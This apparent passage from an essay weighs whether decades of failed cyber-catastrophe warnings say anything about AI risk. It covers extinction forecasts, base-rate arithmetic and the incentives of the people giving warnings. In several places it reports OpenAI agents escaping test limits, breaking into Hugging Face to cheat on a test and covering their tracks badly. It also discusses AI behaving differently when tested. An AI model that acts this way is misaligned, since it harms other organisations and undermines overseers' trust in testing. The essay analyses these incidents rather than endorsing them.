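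The Hugging Face incident supports part of this. Agents in supposedly separate tests shared discoveries and divided up the work. When OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had been misusing, they regained internet access the same day. But the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could cut them off by stopping the tests. An agent that had copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

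Many security specialists dismiss such arguments. Enikos reports that people in the field ridiculed Dario Amodei's warning that an AI agent could take over the internet. Hutchins complained that theories of doom, including those from the AI companies, leave out what hackers actually do and can do. He also thinks constant alarm tires people out and keeps them from taking useful steps such as installing updates. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cyber security agency, accepts that AI brings serious risks, but wrote that managing them doesn't require a new panic every other week.

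Hutchins is persuasive about human attackers, who have used AI for the same crimes and spying as before. His point applies less well to the runaway agent that Dubber and Lazar describe, which would have no hacker behind it. The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In October 2026 a great many organisations reacted to an alarming message by patching quickly or shutting down their sites, so they were not yet too tired of warnings to act. But some experts now say the danger was overblown, and the next warning may get a weaker response.

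People who warn of catastrophe also make weak arguments. Big Technology reports that many people in security see a major AI-driven catastrophe as a matter of when, not if, a phrase that already appeared in headlines about cyberterrorism in 2002. Its example is a group that used AI models from several companies against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, but it concedes that no such attack has brought down a cornerstone institution. The number of targets is evidence of how widely one group can now attack, but only indirect evidence of how much harm it can do to any of them. An AI that learned to operate an unfamiliar power company's controls in a few days would be stronger evidence, because Sandworm needed fourteen months. AI is not known to have done that in any of these attacks.

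## What the cyber precedent can and cannot show about AI risk

The history of cyber warnings is a good reason to doubt that criminals or states with AI will soon cause a cyber catastrophe, because most of the obstacles that stopped earlier attackers are still there. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, and it provides almost no evidence about human extinction, which the cyber warnings never predicted. Sceptics often use that history to dismiss all of these fears.

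Their argument became topical in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his AI work, called that figure "not unreasonable" (Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). He also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

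The forecast soon became more alarming as it was repeated. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave the odds as more than 10 per cent by 2030, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Shortening the period for a 10 per cent risk from ten years to the end of 2030 raises the annual risk from about 1 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

### The argument from precedent

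Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list of large cyber losses, had already compared the two fears in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argued that people were reacting to AI as they had to cyber war. They feared something unfamiliar, extrapolated far beyond the evidence and began treating it as a matter of national survival. He warned that such fear "may take decades to unwind", as the fear of cyber war has.

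Johansmeyer's evidence includes the number of warnings about AI that rely on words like "could" and "may", which he takes as a sign that experience is lacking. But he uses the same words when he says that fear of AI could lead to needless escalation. Anybody writing about the future has to use them, so readers can't judge from these words whether a forecast is sound.

James Lewis, who had mocked the idea of a digital Pearl Harbor, goes further in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the predictions of the 1960s and 1970s that the world would run out of food. In August 2026 The Economist made a similar point about computer security alone, in an article republished as Mint's *Fears of AI-induced armageddon are overdone* (2026). It noted that the L0pht hackers' testimony in 1998, Leon Panetta's "cyber Pearl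 Harbor" speech in 2012 and the new wave of alarm in 2026 came fourteen years apart. But L0pht's testimony is a doubtful example of a failed prediction, because the hackers described what they could do to the internet and never predicted that anyone would do it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) looks furthest back. He quotes a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller thinks today's forecasters are more careful, since anyone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity is still here in ten years.

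These writers argue that past alarms were false, so this one probably is too. They also argue that the people warning about AI have the same incentives as the people who warned about cyber war, and that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy. The argument about policy could be true even if the danger is real.

### Counting false alarms

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the AI forecast *AI 2027*, gives the most direct reply to the argument from past false alarms. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that a list of fears that came to nothing proves very little, because anyone can make a list of dangers that people took too lightly. His own list includes tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. He says a sceptic who uses past false alarms against a new warning would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Nobody has done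 this, and he suspects it may be impossible.

His demand is reasonable, but the share of earlier warnings that came true is a better guide to a new warning than the number of neglected dangers. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 loud warnings of catastrophe come true, and that another 20 catastrophes arrive with hardly any warning. The sceptics would be right that most loud warnings are false, and Alexander that people overlook many dangers. We would judge a new warning by the 5 per cent figure, and even that would be far too high to ignore if the warning was about the death of everyone on Earth.

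Writers also disagree about which warnings came true. Mueller treats the prediction about the next European war as a false alarm, while Alexander cites the Second World War as a fulfilled prophecy of mass death. Each is partly right. Armies hardly used the poison gas that people had feared, and European civilisation survived, but the war killed more than 50 million people.

The same problem affects one of Lewis's examples. He compares a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would very quickly kill tens of millions with the 7 million who died of Covid-19. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years. Predicting a pandemic of that order a year before it arrived was a good forecast, so it is odd to list it among the failures.

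Lewis and Mueller also chose their examples because the predictions had failed. Alexander points out that an example someone looked for is much weaker evidence than one drawn at random. The cyber warnings are better evidence than most such examples because they form a long series about one subject, and researchers have systematically searched newspapers and speeches for them.

Fear of technological apocalypse is fairly modern, which counts against another version of the argument, that people always think a new technology will end the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is sympathetic to the sceptics, describes a long run of predictions that technology would destroy civilisation but finds almost none during the Industrial Revolution. The closest was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. The fear became common in the century in which people built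 weapons that could kill hundreds of millions. The article also concedes that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

Of the warnings about AI, the failed cyber warnings count most against predictions that people will use it to cause a cyber catastrophe, because these repeat the old prediction with a better tool. The attacker still has to learn how a particular power station works, and the victims can still restore their software from backups. If AI could quickly work out how a particular station works, the failed warnings would be much weaker evidence.

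The failed predictions of cyber catastrophe are weaker evidence against warnings about loss of control of AI. Explanations of why no catastrophe happened that rely on what attackers want don't apply to an AI agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Earlier programs that escaped their makers' control, such as the Morris worm and NotPetya, did not cause a catastrophe, but unlike OpenAI's agents, they could not change their approach when something blocked them.

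The cyber warnings are nearly irrelevant to the risk of extinction from AI. Even in Richard Clarke's scenario of blackouts and poison gas, the deaths numbered in the thousands, and most people who fear extinction expect a cause other than computer failure, such as an engineered disease. Mueller's examples from the nuclear age are more relevant, since a nuclear war might have killed a large part of humanity. But he also agrees with a newspaper editorial that argued society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why the nuclear warnings didn't come true, the warnings may have helped bring about that restraint, and they are poor evidence that a warning about AI can safely be ignored.

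### What thirty-five quiet years are worth

No cyber catastrophe occurred in the thirty-five years between Winn Schwartau's warning to Congress in 1991 and the end of 2026. If the risk had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 70 per cent (0.99^35). Other assumptions give very different results.

| Assumed yearly risk | Chance of 35 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
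|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 97% | 1% |
| 1% throughout | 70% | 10% |
| 5% throughout | 17% | 40% |
| 10% throughout | 2.5% | 65% |
| 0.01% in the first year, growing by a fifth every year | 74% | 82% |

So the quiet years are strong evidence against a constant yearly risk of 10 per cent and fairly good evidence against 5 per cent. They barely help distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

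Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a forecast by adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary quiet year to it. This gives 1 catastrophe in 37 years, or a chance of about 2.7 per cent for the next year. The chance that next year will be quiet is then 36/37. If it is, the chance of another quiet year after that is 37/38, and so on up to 45/46 for the tenth year. Multiplying these ten fractions gives 36/46, which is a 78 per cent chance of ten more quiet years and a 22 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

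These figures are less certain than they look, because when an event has never happened, the starting assumption can change the answer by a factor of two. Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. Hardly anybody believed that in 1991. Another common rule, based on the work of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half a catastrophe and half a quiet year to the record, and gives 1.4 per cent for the next year and about 12 per cent for the next ten.

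The starting assumption matters even more when the record is shorter. If we apply Laplace's rule to an AI catastrophe and start counting from ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, four years without a catastrophe would imply a 17 per cent chance of one in the next year and a 67 per cent chance in the next ten. These figures are not evidence that AI is dangerous, because with so short a record they mostly reflect the rule's starting assumption.

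The most important assumption in these calculations is that the risk stays the same from year to year. In the last row of the table, the risk starts at one in ten thousand and grows by a fifth every year. Compared with a constant risk of 1 per cent, this makes a quiet record slightly more likely, but it also makes a catastrophe in the next ten years about eight times as likely. We therefore can't tell from quiet years alone whether the risk is constant or growing.

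If the risk of a cyber catastrophe had been growing by a fifth every year, we might expect large attacks short of catastrophe to have become steadily more expensive too. The attacks on Johansmeyer's list didn't, although his figures for the early years are doubtful. But the list ends in 2024, before AI could carry out most of an attack by itself. The risk probably didn't grow steeply before then, and the record since then is too short to show whether it has begun to.

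The calculation also shows a limit to what the cyber record could prove, even if AI were exactly the same kind of danger. Hubinger's forecast is equivalent to a little over 1 per cent a year. At that rate, thirty-five quiet years are the most likely outcome, so a record as long and quiet as the cyber one would not refute him. Mueller is right that a quiet decade would hardly count against such a forecast. It would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.11 (1 divided by 0.9) towards someone who thought the risk was zero.

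### Whether AI belongs in the same class

All of this assumes that cyber attacks are a suitable reference class for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of AI catastrophe, don't think a suitable class exists. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, as with poker. AI risk has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that differ widely.

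Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed, compares two sets of forecasts. Nine experts gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 people, including some with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by 2100. Véliz concludes that the forecasters are clueless. Part of the gap arises because the first forecast covers a less extreme outcome and a longer period, but that can hardly explain a factor of eighty.

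If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has no reference class, sceptics also can't use the failed cyber warnings to show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake, using history instead to explain how technology spreads. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to notice problems.

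Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because measurements can't reveal what leaders will do. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, one that acts against its makers' intentions, is like the asteroid risk. It may be zero, and research could show whether it is.

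Tests of embedded chips had removed most of the grounds for alarm about Y2K before the deadline arrived. But an AI system, unlike a chip, might behave differently when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and think advances in AI will help detect it. People who fear superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable system would pass every test for as long as it needed to.

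"AI as Normal Technology" argued in 2025 that a system that pursued its goals by unacceptable means would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. In a sense, this happened when OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, since they misbehaved during testing. But they did real damage to another company at that stage, and the essay had assumed that most harm would come from AI already in use.

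In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. In 2025 they had thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders. Now they thought AI agents might plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, although they weren't certain.

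These are substantial concessions, and they support the reply that AI has changed too quickly for old records to be a safe guide. But Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents bear out one of their central claims, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is reasonable evidence for their claim, but it is limited because agents that hid their tracks well wouldn't be in the record.

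The best sceptical arguments about extinction are about how it would happen, and don't depend on precedent. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter AI might trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered that building a pathogen depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of steps right, and that an attempt would probably fail. He said that if the work were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

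Researchers at RAND studied extinction by nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, according to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). One of them, Michael Vermeer, calls the numerical forecasts prophecies because they all depend on untestable assumptions. His criticism applies to very low forecasts as well as high ones. The obstacles are better evidence because other researchers can examine each one and ask whether AI reduces it.

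### Only survivors keep records

Extinction raises a further problem, because survivors can never find their own species' extinction in the historical record. If a thousand planets each faced a 5 per cent risk of extinction every year for thirty-five years, about 166 would survive. Historians on those planets would find no extinction in their past, just like historians on a planet that had never been in danger.

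Survival may be some evidence that the risk is low, though some people conclude that it is no evidence at all. Suppose there were also a thousand completely safe planets. There would then be 1,000 historians on safe planets and 166 on dangerous ones, so a historian who didn't know which kind of planet they were on should put the odds that it was safe at about six to one. Philosophers disagree about whether we may reason as if we had been picked at random from such a group.

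This dispute matters less for AI than it seems to. The computers of 1995 or 2010 could not have killed everybody, so our survival in those years is very little evidence about systems that might be able to. The problem doesn't affect the cyber record much either, because a cyber catastrophe would leave many people alive to write about it. The absence of one is therefore real evidence.

### Incentives, again

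Lewis says that companies and commentators have learned to win attention with stories of apocalypse. Philip Ball, in Prospect, argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by presenting its founders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. Both arguments resemble what critics said about security contractors, who warned of an attack and then sold protection against it.

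Warnings about the misuse of AI resemble the cyber warnings most closely. Anthropic reports on criminals who use its models, and it has given selected companies a special version of Claude that finds security flaws. So Anthropic both warns of the threat and helps supply the defence, as the contractors did.

Warnings about loss of control and extinction are different, because the danger comes from the speaker's own product. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that such warnings are terrible marketing because they encourage politicians to pause development just when the companies need to grow quickly and sell shares to the public. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves some extra weight, as James Clapper's testimony did in 2015. But a warning can hurt the industry and still help the person who gives it. The article notes that researchers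 who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. A large company might also welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The L.A. Times relays reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus mentions "existential risks to humanity". This recent warning is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies put every danger they can think of into a prospectus, partly so that investors can't sue them later for leaving something out.

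The AI companies' interests therefore point both ways, and it is hard to say how much less weight their warnings deserve.

### Fear and policy

Johansmeyer mainly worries that fear of AI will push governments into treating it as a contest between states, in which each threatens retaliation to deter the others. He says they have already made this mistake with cyber war. He also thinks the fear takes attention and money away from Russia, food security and natural disasters. Lewis is more concerned about regulation, and thinks that turning the many proposed rules for responsible AI into law would hold back economic growth and hurt the poor more than the rich.

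The cyber history supports this only in part. Marcus Sachs recalled that officials had prepared for a computer attack and not for the hijackings of 2001, which is some evidence that a vivid threat can draw attention away from others. But the warnings about cyber war led mostly to larger budgets, new offices and voluntary standards, and much of that spending went toward weaknesses that spies and thieves were already exploiting. It would be hard to show that the United States would have been better off with less computer security.

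The mistake Johansmeyer fears is also more likely with some AI risks than others. A government that suspects a rival of using AI to attack its power grid may well threaten to retaliate. Threats are useless against a company's own AI agent once the company has lost control of it. For extinction risk, the greater danger may be that governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. That would concentrate power, and a single flaw in a widely used model could then expose everyone who relied on it.

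"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Some of its proposals should help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, including early warning systems, compulsory accident reports, whistleblower protection and better tools for the people who defend computers. Others involve a trade-off, such as making powerful models freely available, which would give more defenders access to them but make it impossible to take a model back if it proved uncontrollable. People who fear superintelligence want fewer copies under tighter control, and no compromise gives both sides what they want.

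Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* draws a similar lesson about computer security. The editors report that Anthropic's project found more than 129,000 flaws in four months, while a Google study found that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws found in the first half of the year. They want the government to give more defenders access to the best AI and to require automatic updates in the software it buys. The 0.2 per cent figure offers limited reassurance because a single flaw can do widespread damage, and WannaCry and NotPetya both spread through the same one. The editors are right that repairs are the bottleneck. They cite a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

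Some people use the cyber precedent to argue for more preparation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are a normal accident* compares the Hugging Face break-in to the Morris worm, an accident that frightened institutions into preparing for deliberate attacks. (It repeats the claim that the worm infected 10 per cent of the internet, a figure based on a guess.) The comparison is good, although several suppliers were slow to fix the holes the worm had used.

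Forecasts could also be much easier to check. *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*, from Pessimists Archive, compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everybody, with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine and later said that he had got only the dates wrong. It asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, a question that anybody who forecasts a disaster should be able to answer. A date alone doesn't help much when the forecast is a 10 per cent chance of disaster, though, and Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction of extinction.

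A better test is to ask forecasters about smaller harms that would probably come first. Harford describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasts for the largest disaster are below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Nobody can check those forecasts soon, but researchers can check the ones for smaller losses much earlier and more often. Their accuracy will be some evidence about the method, although a forecaster who predicts billion-pound losses well could still predict extinction badly.

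*AI 2027* shows why a forecast should specify what its date refers to. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, teases its forecasters because 2027, the year they had called most likely, was only six weeks away. But in the scenario he quotes, the AI doesn't kill people until the middle of 2030. A quiet 2027 might therefore count against the forecast of how fast AI would improve, but it wouldn't settle the forecast of extinction. Pinker also reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, but that estimate has no date, so no number of quiet years could show it was wrong.

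Published evidence would help both sides of the debate. After Eligible Receiver, the Pentagon kept its evidence about the power grid secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face break-in, but it still chose what to release. Compulsory reporting would make the record more complete and make it harder for a company to exaggerate or hide a danger.

Precautions that pay for themselves are the easiest to agree on. The attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner about $3.1 billion. A backup system for medical payments costing $300 million a year would roughly break even if it prevented one such attack every ten years, even without a cyber catastrophe. Keeping manual controls on pumps, storing copies of data away from the main network, and watching AI agents closely during testing also pay for themselves without a catastrophe.

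A long pause in AI development would delay new medicines and other benefits for everybody, so it makes sense only if the chance of a much larger disaster is high enough and a pause would reduce it. The record of cyber predictions can't show whether either condition is met. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at one in a million can both accept everything in that record and still disagree about whether to pause.
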